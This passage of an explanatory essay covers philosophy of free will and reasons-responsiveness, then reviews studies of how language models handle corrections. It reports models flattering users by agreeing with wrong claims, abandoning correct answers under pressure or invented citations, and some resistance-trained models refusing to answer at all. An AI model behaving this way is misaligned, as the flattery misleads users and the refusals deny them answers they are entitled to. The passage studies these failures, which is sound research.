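This reply does not affect the two-lamp box, which receives the announcement and has almost nothing to calculate. In "Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life" (1968), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman considered someone who does not set out to defy predictions. He argued that a deterministic world could contain a book that correctly described his whole life, and that he could read it without making it false. Every entry he read in advance would have to be a fixed point, meaning that he would still do what it described after reading it. Nobody could write such a book for a reader who defied every entry. Rummens and Cuypers accept that Goldman's book is possible but call it a "quirky exception".

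They think Goldman was wrong to blame failed predictions on the predictor's lack of knowledge. Suppose a computer has to print "1" or "2" for the box to read, and prints "1" whenever it can't find a true answer. It prints "1", and the box lights lamp 2. Even if the computer worked all this out beforehand, it can't print the right answer, because if it printed "2", the box would light lamp 1.

Someone in the next room can write "lamp 2" on a slip of paper and be right. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between this observer and the computer by counting equations. The initial state of the world determines both the computer's printed prediction, P, and the lamp, A. The observer makes a separate prediction, P*, which only has to equal A. The computer has no separate quantity to adjust. Its prediction is correct only if P = A, and the initial state may already have determined that P and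 A will differ.

Strictly speaking, deterministic laws guarantee successful prediction only to an observer outside the universe, since anything inside it might affect what it predicts. In practice, this effect is often negligible. Astronomers can predict Jupiter's position because the gravity of their computers barely affects its orbit, and a prediction written on a slip of paper in another room doesn't affect the box as long as the box can't read it. Even in the two-lamp case, the state of the world and the laws allow only one outcome. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no bearing on the nature of determinism. The paradox does show that a person can know what a system will do and still be unable to tell the system truthfully.

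### Unpredictability as a test of free will

Some writers have nevertheless connected free will with unpredictability. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that people feel free because they can't know their decisions before making them. His proof contains something very like the two-lamp box. Suppose a program could always predict, within a set number of steps, whether any given program would answer yes or no within that number of steps. Someone could then write a program that ran the predictor on its own code and gave the opposite answer in the same number of steps, apart from technicalities. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no such predictor can exist. Any general method of prediction must sometimes take more steps than the decision it predicts.

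The theorem rules out a general shortcut, but particular decisions can still be easy to predict. Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, while his wife knew exactly what he would order. The theorem also limits only the number of steps a prediction takes, so a fast enough computer could still finish before the person decides. Lloyd imagines one that does this by simulating the person's brain.

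In Lloyd's test, a system asks itself four questions. Is it a decider? Does it decide by reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can it model, at least in part, its own behaviour and other deciders' behaviour? Can it predict its own decisions? A system that truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd thinks that a thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself, while a phone's operating system seems to meet the criteria. He admits that someone could wire a trivial machine to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions. Even a system that passes honestly would only be likely to regard itself as free, which is a weaker claim than that it is free.

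In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) makes unpredictability part of free will. On his account, an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately replace it with a random one. In his example, an agent that has to travel up to ten kilometres drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is fine. On a fine day it chooses to walk, but a switch may then trigger a random draw among driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is. Sanchis suggests that staying can represent a veto.

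He counts it in the model's favour that an ordinary chess program does not qualify. But a programmer could make one qualify by adding a switch and a random number generator, which would only make it blunder more often. The veto isn't much like a refusal either, because if all four options are equally likely, the agent stays at home a quarter of the time after any draw, whether or not it has a reason to stay.

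List denies that free will requires unpredictability. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something else, but he still chooses it. They can predict his choice because they understand his reasons. The same applies to accepting a claim. Anyone who knows the route planner's figures can predict that it will adopt the highway authority's report of a closed bridge, and random lapses would not improve its judgement. Rummens and Cuypers similarly find it implausible that you lose your freedom to help a neighbour fix his shed because someone correctly predicted that you would.

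### How little defiance requires

Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, asks whether anything would prevent you from defying every prediction about yourself, and expects most people to say no. A machine can do the same with a single inverter, an electronic part that turns an "on" signal into "off" and an "off" signal into "on".

Rummens and Cuypers are more interested in mechanisms that defy a prediction only under certain conditions. A person might defy a prediction after learning that the predictor wanted to manipulate her, but otherwise see no reason to. They call this "take-it-or-leave-it control" and suspect that it is an essential part of free agency. But the pattern is easy to build by adding a second switch to the box, so that it defies announced predictions when the switch is on and conforms to them when it is off. The pattern alone does not determine whether the switch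 stands for a reason or whether the box can assess that reason.

The original box has no way of appraising an announcement, so when it registers one and acts against it, this only looks like rejection. It responds identically to a careful calculation and a random guess. It is also easy to influence, since anyone who wants it to light lamp 2 only has to announce lamp 1.

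## Accepting and rejecting for reasons

Unlike the two-lamp box, a person who turns down a bad argument would usually have accepted a better one. Many compatibilists think this sensitivity to reasons is the control that responsible action requires. The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of it.

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes regulative control, where an agent really could do something else, from guidance control, where the agent steers the action in a suitable way, even if there is no alternative. In Frankfurt's example, Jones has only guidance control, because he decides for himself but could not have decided otherwise. Fischer thinks responsibility needs only guidance control. He finds the case that determinism rules out regulative control fairly strong, but leaves the question open.

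In this theory, control belongs to a "mechanism", the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism must respond to reasons and be the agent's own, and the second requirement is a separate problem for designed systems. Frankfurt's example helps explain why the theory examines the process and not the whole agent. The route planner's monitor would have forced it to adopt the report of a closed bridge, so planner and monitor together would have adopted that report however bad it was. But the monitor never acted, and the routine that led to the adoption would have declined a worthless report if left to run.

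### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Responding to a reason requires receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and actions. *Responsibility and Control* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1998) sets a stricter standard for receptivity than for reactivity.

*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) uses the example of a concert ticket to explain the theory. The example can also show how the degrees of responsiveness differ. Suppose three people each buy a ticket for $50, and each would have sufficient reason not to buy at any price above $200.

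| Buyer | Prices she recognises as too high | Prices she would refuse to pay | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Everything above $200 | Everything above $200 | Strong |
| Beth | Everything above $200 | Everything above $1,000 | Moderate |
| Cora | $5 million, but not $6 million | $5 million | Weak |

A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever it operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises that reason and acts on it. This standard is too demanding. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong, could resist, and steals anyway. He isn't strongly responsive, but his weakness hardly excuses him.

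Weak responsiveness requires only one possible scenario in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. That requirement is too weak, because a shoplifter could meet it even if they would put the goods back only when a teenager in the café next door was reading a particular novel.

Moderate responsiveness requires an agent to recognize reasons in a regular pattern and to react to them in at least one case. To check the pattern, Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who asks the agent about real and hypothetical situations. The answers must make sense to someone who knows the agent's values and beliefs, and they must be grounded in reality to some degree. Beth passes, since she knows which prices are too high even when she gives in to temptation. Cora would have to explain why $5 million is too much for a concert but $6 million is not.

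In their view, one reaction is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece": a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Beth's refusal to pay $1,001 would then show that she could have refused to pay $300. Todd and Tognazzini note that many commentators have criticised this claim. The claim is especially doubtful for software. A programmer could add a line that stops the route planner whenever a report contains the word "flood", while every other report has no effect. The planner's reaction to that word would not be evidence that it could react to anything else.

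### Testing a system that had only one possible output

The theory suggests testing whether the response changes when the reasons change but the mechanism stays the same. This test works even if determinism is true. Fischer stresses that the other scenarios matter because they reveal the dispositions of the actual process. The agent does not need access to those scenarios. Similarly, engineers learn how much weight a beam can bear by loading similar beams until they break.

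This test can actually be run on software. An engineer can copy the route planner, leave its code and stored figures unchanged, and give each copy a different report about the bridge. Of the three single reports described earlier, only the highway authority's makes a copy reroute drivers, and any stronger report would have the same effect. A defender of the Consequence Argument can accept these results and still deny that the original planner had an alternative. Fischer would agree that the test doesn't give the planner one. In *My Way Precis*, he says he doesn't want our status as agents to depend on what theoretical physicists conclude.

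It can be hard to decide what counts as part of the mechanism. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to agree with customers, and the chatbot then accepts a customer's mistaken claim. If testers keep the instruction in place, the chatbot may accept every claim they try. If they remove it, the chatbot may sensibly accept some claims and reject others, even though its weights are the same. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, face a similar choice about Marcia, who is depressed and fails to pick up a friend from the airport as promised. They treat her depressed reasoning as the mechanism and ask how it would respond to other reasons. By the same approach, the testers should keep the instruction, because it helped produce the reply.

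### A thermostat and a spam filter

A thermostat registers temperature and responds to it in a perfectly regular pattern, but it can't discount a misleading reading. If you hold a candle near its sensor, it switches the heating off even though the room is cold. It also doesn't respond to other reasons for turning the heating off, such as the house being empty. It responds only to temperature, which is often a reason to turn the heating on or off, and it doesn't appraise anything.

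A spam filter comes closer. Suppose it starts with even odds that a message is spam, multiplies them by 20 for the word "lottery" and by 5 for "winner", and moves the message to the junk folder if the odds exceed 9 to 1. A message with both words reaches odds of 100 to 1 and goes to junk. A third suspicious word would only raise the odds, so the filter avoids Cora's mistake. It combines evidence for and against spam, and the result determines where the message goes.

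Suppose that the sender pastes in a paragraph from the minutes of a meeting, and the ordinary office words in it divide the odds by 40, to 2.5. The filter then delivers the message. Anyone reading it can see that the minutes are no reason to trust the lottery. The filter responds to words that usually appear in honest messages, and a spammer who knows this can add those words to a dishonest one.

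### The wasp and the cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of behaviour that looks intelligent until someone tests it. A female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. In the popular story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and she does this forty times if the experimenter keeps moving it. She has apparently just learned that the burrow is fine, but she never treats this as a reason to skip the inspection.

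The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted the story in a 1982 magazine column and coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless routine, which he considered the opposite of what people feel they are. Daniel Dennett used it in *Elbow Room* (1984) to describe a common fear about free will, that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Hofstadter and Dennett had taken it from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote popular books about the brain. Wooldridge's likely source, a 1931 survey of biology, describes another experiment with the opposite result in the same paragraph. The original observer, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, had also found a colony whose wasps soon stopped falling for the trick.

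| Observer | Wasps tested | What happened when the prey moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Several colonies of one *Sphex* species | One wasp repeated the inspection 40 times; in another colony, some wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One American *Sphex*, on three days | She took the prey straight in each day, after at most seven repeats |
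| Baerends, 1941 | An *Ammophila* species, which hunts caterpillars | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp changed her routine |
| Teschner, 1959 | Another *Ammophila* species | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the inspection all 15 times, 10 broke the routine, and 9 gave up or did not finish for other reasons |

The repeated visit may not be pointless. Teschner observed that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. If the visit is useful each time, moving the cricket does not give the wasp sufficient reason to skip it. A test for responsiveness to reasons therefore depends on the tester being right about what the reasons are.

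The wasps that Baerends studied were also flexible in other tasks. They look after several nests at once and inspect each one before bringing more food. When Baerends changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests, the wasps adjusted how many they brought, sometimes into the following day. So one process in an animal can respond to circumstances while another mostly repeats itself, which supports Fischer and Ravizza's decision to assess mechanisms one at a time.

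Keijzer suggests that the story survives partly because the experimenter seems to have complete control over the wasp. He cites an experiment by Barrett and Johnson in which moving displays usually looked alive to people, but not to those who could start them at will. If he is right, people may be quick to deny that a designed machine judges anything simply because they know somebody controls it.

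### Counting sound and unsound corrections

A system that changes its answer whenever someone objects can look open-minded, and one that never changes its answer can look principled. A simple score exposes both. It is offered here only as an illustration and is not part of Fischer and Ravizza's theory:

acceptance difference = share of sound corrections accepted − share of unsound corrections accepted

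A system that accepts everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that rejects everything scores 0 − 0 = 0. A system that accepts 90% of sound corrections and 80% of unsound ones scores only 0.1, because it accepts most corrections whether or not they are sound. Rates of 80% and 10% give 0.7. The language model described earlier, with rates of 95% and 2%, scores 0.93. A system that accepted only unsound corrections would score −1, and it would have to be very good at telling them from sound ones.

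Counting correct verdicts can rank a system that accepts every correction above one that responds to whether corrections are sound. Suppose that 90 out of 100 corrections are sound. The system that accepts everything gets 90 verdicts right, although its verdicts don't depend on the corrections. A system that accepts 80% of sound corrections and 10% of unsound ones gets only 81 right, 72 by accepting and 9 by rejecting. An experiment that records only how often a chatbot gives up a wrong answer has the same weakness, because good judgement and a habit of giving in can produce the same result.

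The score depends on which corrections are in the set. Rejecting "two and two make five" is easier than rejecting a plausible mistake in a tax calculation, so the same system can score well on one set and badly on another. If all the sound corrections and none of the unsound ones include a citation, a system can also score 1 by accepting whatever has a citation. Testers can check for this by moving the citations to the unsound corrections.

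### When only a fire will do

The philosopher Alfred Mele objected that reacting to a single reason shows too little control. In his example, quoted in *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza 2000), Fred is so afraid of leaving his house that he has not gone out for ten years, even for his daughter's wedding. He is even more afraid of fire, so he would have left if the house had been burning. Fred therefore reacts to at least one sufficient reason to go out, and he seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home, assuming that he isn't to blame for his phobia.

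Fischer and Ravizza answer that Fred's fear is strong but not irresistible, which makes him different from someone whose brain a scientist is stimulating to keep them indoors. They count Fred as responsible but would not blame him, because they treat blame as a separate question. Fischer later said that he could accept a stricter condition, under which reactions to very extreme incentives might not count.

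Coates and Swenson treat responsiveness as a matter of degree. They compare Marcia with Thomas, who also leaves a friend at the airport, but does so because he wants to watch a film. Both would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire. Coates and Swenson measure responsiveness by how far circumstances would have to differ from the actual ones before each of them reacted. Marcia would have needed a much bigger change, so she is less responsible than Thomas.

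A machine can be in Fred's position. Suppose someone raises the route planner's threshold from 0.9 to 0.99999. When the highway authority reports the closure, the planner still raises the probability to 0.96, but it keeps sending drivers over the bridge. Starting from a probability of 0.2, it would now need a single report with a likelihood ratio of about 400,000 to change the route. The planner is receptive to evidence and would react to some possible report, so it passes the minimal test. But its acceptance difference is 0 on any set of ordinary reports. It rejects the authority's report, but drivers can't infer from the rejection whether the report is reliable. A graded test therefore fits this case better than the minimal test, which requires only one hypothetical reaction.

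Averages have the opposite problem, because they can hide a single blind spot. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who can recognise that slapping people hurts them and that this is a reason not to do it, unless the person is you. His recognition of reasons is regular almost everywhere. If that is enough for responsibility, Tony is responsible for slapping you, although he cannot recognise the reason not to. If it isn't, he is not responsible for slapping anyone else either, although he knows that it hurts them. Todd and Tognazzini propose also requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present.

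The same condition makes sense for acceptance. If a typing error gave the highway authority's reports a ratio of 1, the planner would treat them as worthless while weighing every other source correctly. Its good record with the other sources would not show that it had properly appraised these reports.

### Tracking a reason and grasping it

Some philosophers took the wasp story to show a lack of understanding. Keijzer quotes Ruth Millikan, who thought the wasp did not understand the purpose of her activity well enough to know when she had achieved it. The story was a poor basis for that verdict, but the verdict relies on a useful distinction between tracking a reason and grasping it. A system tracks a reason if its response varies reliably with that reason. To grasp the reason, the system must also treat it as counting for or against something, which involves knowing how much it counts and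 when it stops counting.

Fischer and Ravizza seem to require that people, at least, grasp their reasons. In a passage that *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* quotes, they ask whether the agent "sees why one reason is stronger than another". Coates and Swenson similarly describe Eric, who treats a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but not a price of $1,001 or $5,000. They conclude that he has failed to grasp the significance of the price. But consistent choices don't show that a system grasps the reasons for them. A program with the rule "refuse any price above $200" would match Ana's choices exactly without any idea of what money is for.

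A harder test is whether the planner adjusts when its evidence becomes less reliable. Suppose someone breaks into the highway authority's website and posts false closures, and the planner receives a news report about it. The planner still multiplies the odds by 99 for every closure on the site. A human dispatcher who knew why the authority deserved trust would stop relying on the website and start again once the authority confirmed by phone that it had regained control. A programmer could add a rule for hacked websites, but the planner would still make the same mistake if the authority published last year's list in error.

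Perhaps grasping a reason consists in handling enough of these cases, including ones that nobody prepared for. Grasping would then come in degrees, and a system could do it even if it were deterministic and had a designer. Critics may reply that a system that handles more cases is only tracking reasons better, not grasping them. They then need to explain what else a person does when she takes something as a reason.

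One answer is that she judges it to be a reason. Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) suggests why such a judgment can't be required every time. The Tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise then asks for a fourth premise linking the first three to the conclusion, and so on without end. To reach a conclusion, a reasoner must at some point draw it from the premises without first accepting another premise that permits the step. A person's reasoning, like the planner's, therefore depends on some rules that she simply follows.

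A person can respond to a reason without being conscious of it as a reason. A driver may brake before she knows what alarmed her, and she has still responded to the child running into the road. If what she saw turns out to have been a shadow, she can recognise her mistake and take her foot off the brake.

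## How language models handle corrections, persuasion and planted content

Researchers have tested whether language models respond to reasons. They have challenged the models' right and wrong answers, given them advice and stated how reliable it was, and inserted material directly into their internal computations. These experiments measure how much a model's response depends on whether an influence deserves to be accepted.

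### How stored and supplied facts combine

When a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then asks for the capital, a model has two conflicting sources of information. Its weights favour Canberra because its training text mostly named Canberra as the capital, while its context contains the user's claim. The model combines the two in a single computation.

The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers, often dozens, each with two steps. The attention step copies information from earlier tokens into the current token's list, so the user's "Sydney" can reach the point where the model is about to answer. The feed-forward step transforms the list and can add related information stored in the weights, such as "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia". Each step adds its result to the token's list. After the last layer,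 this becomes the list h, which the model uses to score every possible next token.

Because h is a sum, each token's score is also a sum of contributions, apart from a rescaling step at the end. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Contribution | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Associations stored in the weights | 5 | 2 |
| The user's claim | 0 | 2 |
| Total score | 5 | 4 |

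If Canberra and Sydney were the only two candidates, a lead of 1 would give Canberra a probability of 0.73. If further training doubled the contribution of the user's claim, Sydney would lead 6 to 5, and Canberra's probability would fall to 0.27.

In a real model the contributions are harder to separate, because later layers work on the output of earlier ones. The weights also determine how the attention step reads the context, so a claim in the context has only as much effect as the weights give it. Engineers don't build a separate component to compare what the weights and the context contribute, though training may produce parts of the network that do this. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which Wang and colleagues copied activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, from one run into another to see which of them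 changed the answer. When a model wrongly agreed with a user, its late layers had overridden a correct internal representation.

Early studies tested whether models usually follow the text they are given or their stored knowledge when the two conflict. Jian Xie and colleagues, in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), found that models readily adopted coherent text that contradicted their stored knowledge, but favoured their stored answer when the text contained evidence on both sides. According to *Task Matters* (2025), the response also depends on what knowledge the task requires. A model summarizing a document should report its claims even if they are false, but a model answering a factual question should not simply repeat them. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites findings that models are more likely to adopt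 supplied information if it is plausible, and that text relevant to a question influences them even when people would not find it credible.

Training can shift this balance. After a model has learned to predict text, its makers usually train it further on comparisons between replies, which makes preferred kinds of reply more probable. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that human raters, and the automated raters that learn from them, sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. Training on such preferences could teach a model to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call "sycophancy". *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures sycophancy at successive stages of training, challenges this explanation.

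### Changes towards right and wrong answers

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged answers that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had given to mathematics problems and medical questions. The weakest of the four types of challenge only contradicted the answer, and the others added, in turn, a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. The models changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of 15,345 responses, and from right to wrong in 14.66%.

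Both figures are shares of all responses, so they depend partly on how many first answers were wrong. The roughly three-to-one ratio between them doesn't show that the models were three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. If half the first answers were wrong, the models corrected 87% of their wrong answers and abandoned 29% of their right ones, an acceptance difference of 0.58. If 80% were wrong, they corrected 54% and abandoned 73%, a difference of −0.19. The same totals could therefore come from models that judged challenges fairly well or from models that did worse than chance.

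The models switched to right answers most often when challenged with a bare contradiction, and to wrong answers most often when challenged with an invented citation. This suggests that they responded to the appearance of evidence, much as a spam filter responds to ordinary office words without checking whether the message is honest.

Fanous and colleagues counted changes from wrong to right, as well as from right to wrong, as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this gives the same label to a model that yields to pressure and a model that accepts a valid correction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* counts only changes from right to wrong, because the reverse is "not clearly an error". This measure doesn't penalize a model for accepting good corrections, but it would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers.

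SycEval found that models changed their answers more often when the objection came before their first answer than when it came afterwards (61.75% against 56.52% on the mathematics problems). Gupta and colleagues noticed that at the two weakest levels of objection, the early objection named an alternative answer ("I think the answer is X") and the later one did not. They wrote a version of the later objection that also named an answer, and tested open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Naming an answer made models follow the user more often, by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points across five combinations of model and task. When both objections named an answer, models in three of the five combinations followed the user less often if the objection came first, the opposite of SycEval's result.

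The position of a formatting instruction also mattered. Gupta and colleagues took the instruction to answer with only a letter out of the challenge and put it in the original question, with slightly different wording. On the same 36 questions, this made Qwen2.5-3B abandon right answers 19 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The instruction's position has no bearing on whether the first answer was right, so these changes do not seem to come from a careful weighing of the evidence.

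They also sampled 20 replies to each item, because the most probable reply can hide a model's tendency to give in. If a model abandons its answer in 20% of samples, its most probable reply still keeps the answer, so a test at temperature zero would record no abandonment.

### The effect of a longer reply

Many of these tests require a short answer. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) checked whether that affects the result by asking four small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU (exam questions) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). After each answer, Lee told the model, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply of limited length before giving its final answer.

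| Model and questions | Maximum reply in tokens | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Acceptance difference | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | 0.04 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | 0.30 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 0.09 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | 0.31 | +3.8 |
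| OLMo-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 36.8% | 12.8% | 0.24 | −1.2 |

When allowed longer replies, the Qwen models corrected many more wrong answers, while the rate at which they abandoned right ones changed much less. A longer reply gives the model more computation and lets it build on intermediate steps. In this experiment, the user's objection had the same wording whether the first answer was right or wrong, so it contained no evidence about which answers to change and was useful mainly as a prompt to reconsider. The models that changed wrong answers more often than right ones must have done so by working on the question again.

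Whether the objection improves accuracy also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Lee gives a formula for the change, where a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

With long replies on MMLU, Qwen3-4B got 66% of its first answers right. When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, which added 14.7 points (0.34 × 43.2), and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which removed 9 points (0.66 × 13.6), for a net gain of 5.7 points. OLMo-2-7B also corrected wrong answers at a far higher rate than it abandoned right ones on the science questions. But 76.6% of its first answers were right, so it had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and its accuracy fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. A model can therefore discriminate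 between its right and wrong answers without becoming more accurate when challenged.

A model's words can be a poor guide to whether it has accepted influence. On MMLU, OLMo opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but gave up only 19.7% of its correct answers.

Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B less likely to abandon right answers by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, a technique called activation steering. In a test where the model had to answer at once, the strongest setting reduced abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced corrected wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model changed its answers less often but was no better at distinguishing when it should. Steering did no better on the other models, where the list Lee derived either worked about as well as random numbers or had only a weak effect.

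These experiments used small models, but Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested four commercial or larger open models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and replied to its answers with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" Some models abandoned correct answers under this pressure while others largely resisted it, and initial accuracy alone did not explain the differences. Developers have since released newer models, so these results may not describe the chatbots people use now.

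### Advice from a source of known reliability

When a user asks only "Are you sure?", it is unclear how much a model should change its mind. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Bayes' rule gives the exact amount. The researchers asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, agreed with its answer, disagreed with it, or had given an answer that the message did not reveal. The second model was fictional, so the researchers could pair any advice with any question. They measured the answering model's confidence from its scores for the two options, after adjusting the scores to match how often the model was right.

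Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds in favour of the answer are 4 to 1, and the disagreement multiplies them by 0.3/0.7:

4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71

Odds of 1.71 correspond to a confidence of 63%, so an ideal reasoner would become less sure but keep its answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers studied in most detail, lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount after opposing advice in hidden-answer trials. In this example, that would take its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Agreeing advice raised its confidence by only 1.095 times the ideal amount.

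With a two-way question, an ideal reasoner should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma's switching points were much higher:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On two-choice questions, Gemma usually switched its answer when its confidence was below 77% and an adviser disagreed, even if the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than chance. Sampling explains some of these switches, because Gemma sometimes changed its answer without any advice. More accurate advisers had more influence, but Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight.

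The figures in the table come from trials in which the researchers hid Gemma's first answer by replacing it with "xx". Unlike a person, a model has no record of its earlier answer if it isn't in the context. With opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer in 85% of trials when the answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence when there was no new information.

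Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for why Gemma tends to keep an answer it can see. One was that it was just copying the answer. To check, they asked it to choose the even number from a pair and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was evidently still processing the question.

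Another possibility was that Gemma relied more on anything in its context than on facts stored in its weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant information was in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% of trials) than when it was hidden (33.2%). But the effect disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, with changes in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

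The attachment therefore depends on who the answer is attributed to, which is not evidence of whether the answer is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar bias in six recent open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence.

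A model's stated confidence may not show how good its evidence is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers track the evidence and whether the answer is correct, while the confidence it expresses in words more closely reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer.

### Training a model to resist

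One possible remedy for models that give in too easily is to train them to resist persuasion. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared this with training models to accept persuasion and with training on a balanced mixture of both. To make the training data, they had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn they generated several replies, continued the debate from each one, and gave a reply credit for every right answer it contained or led to. Training then made higher-scoring replies more probable than lower-scoring alternatives.

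The trained models were tested on new debates. In half of them, the model had given a right answer and its opponent argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model was wrong and its opponent was right.

| Model and training | Right after a misleading argument | Right after a helpful argument | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no extra training | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral-7B, resistance only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
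| Mistral-7B, balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training Mistral only to resist persuasion raised its score against misleading arguments by 39 points but lowered its score with helpful arguments by 43. This is partly because, when every preferred reply in the training examples resists the other speaker, a model can fit them by always disagreeing, without learning which arguments are good. In the balanced examples, disagreeing is wrong half the time, so the model can do well only by using something that distinguishes the two halves.

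Llama-3.1-70B did worse after resistance training, even against misleading arguments. In another test, which asked "Are you sure?" after each answer, some training runs produced a model that refused to answer at all. The original model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after the challenge, while the resistance-trained model's fell only from 43.9% to 43.5%. The resistance-trained model had been wrong or silent on most questions from the start, so the size of the drop alone is a misleading measure of reliability. The model with balanced training scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

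To find out what balanced training had taught the models to use, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when Llama-3.1-8B would switch to its opponent's answer. They considered the probability the model gave to each answer, how uncertain it was, how confident each speaker sounded, and whether the new answer was correct. Only the two probabilities made a significant difference, and together they predicted 95.9% of the decisions. The model tended to switch when it gave the opponent's answer a high probability and its own a low one. In that sense, it used its stored knowledge to assess the opponent's claim. This works when plausible answers tend to be true, but it can fail when a surprising correction is right.

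The balanced models distinguish helpful from misleading arguments much better than the originals do, but this does not settle whether they choose. An incompatibilist can accept every figure in the table and still deny that the model had an alternative, as with the tests on copies of the route planner. Compatibilists would expect the same figures, so more experiments of this kind would not resolve the disagreement.

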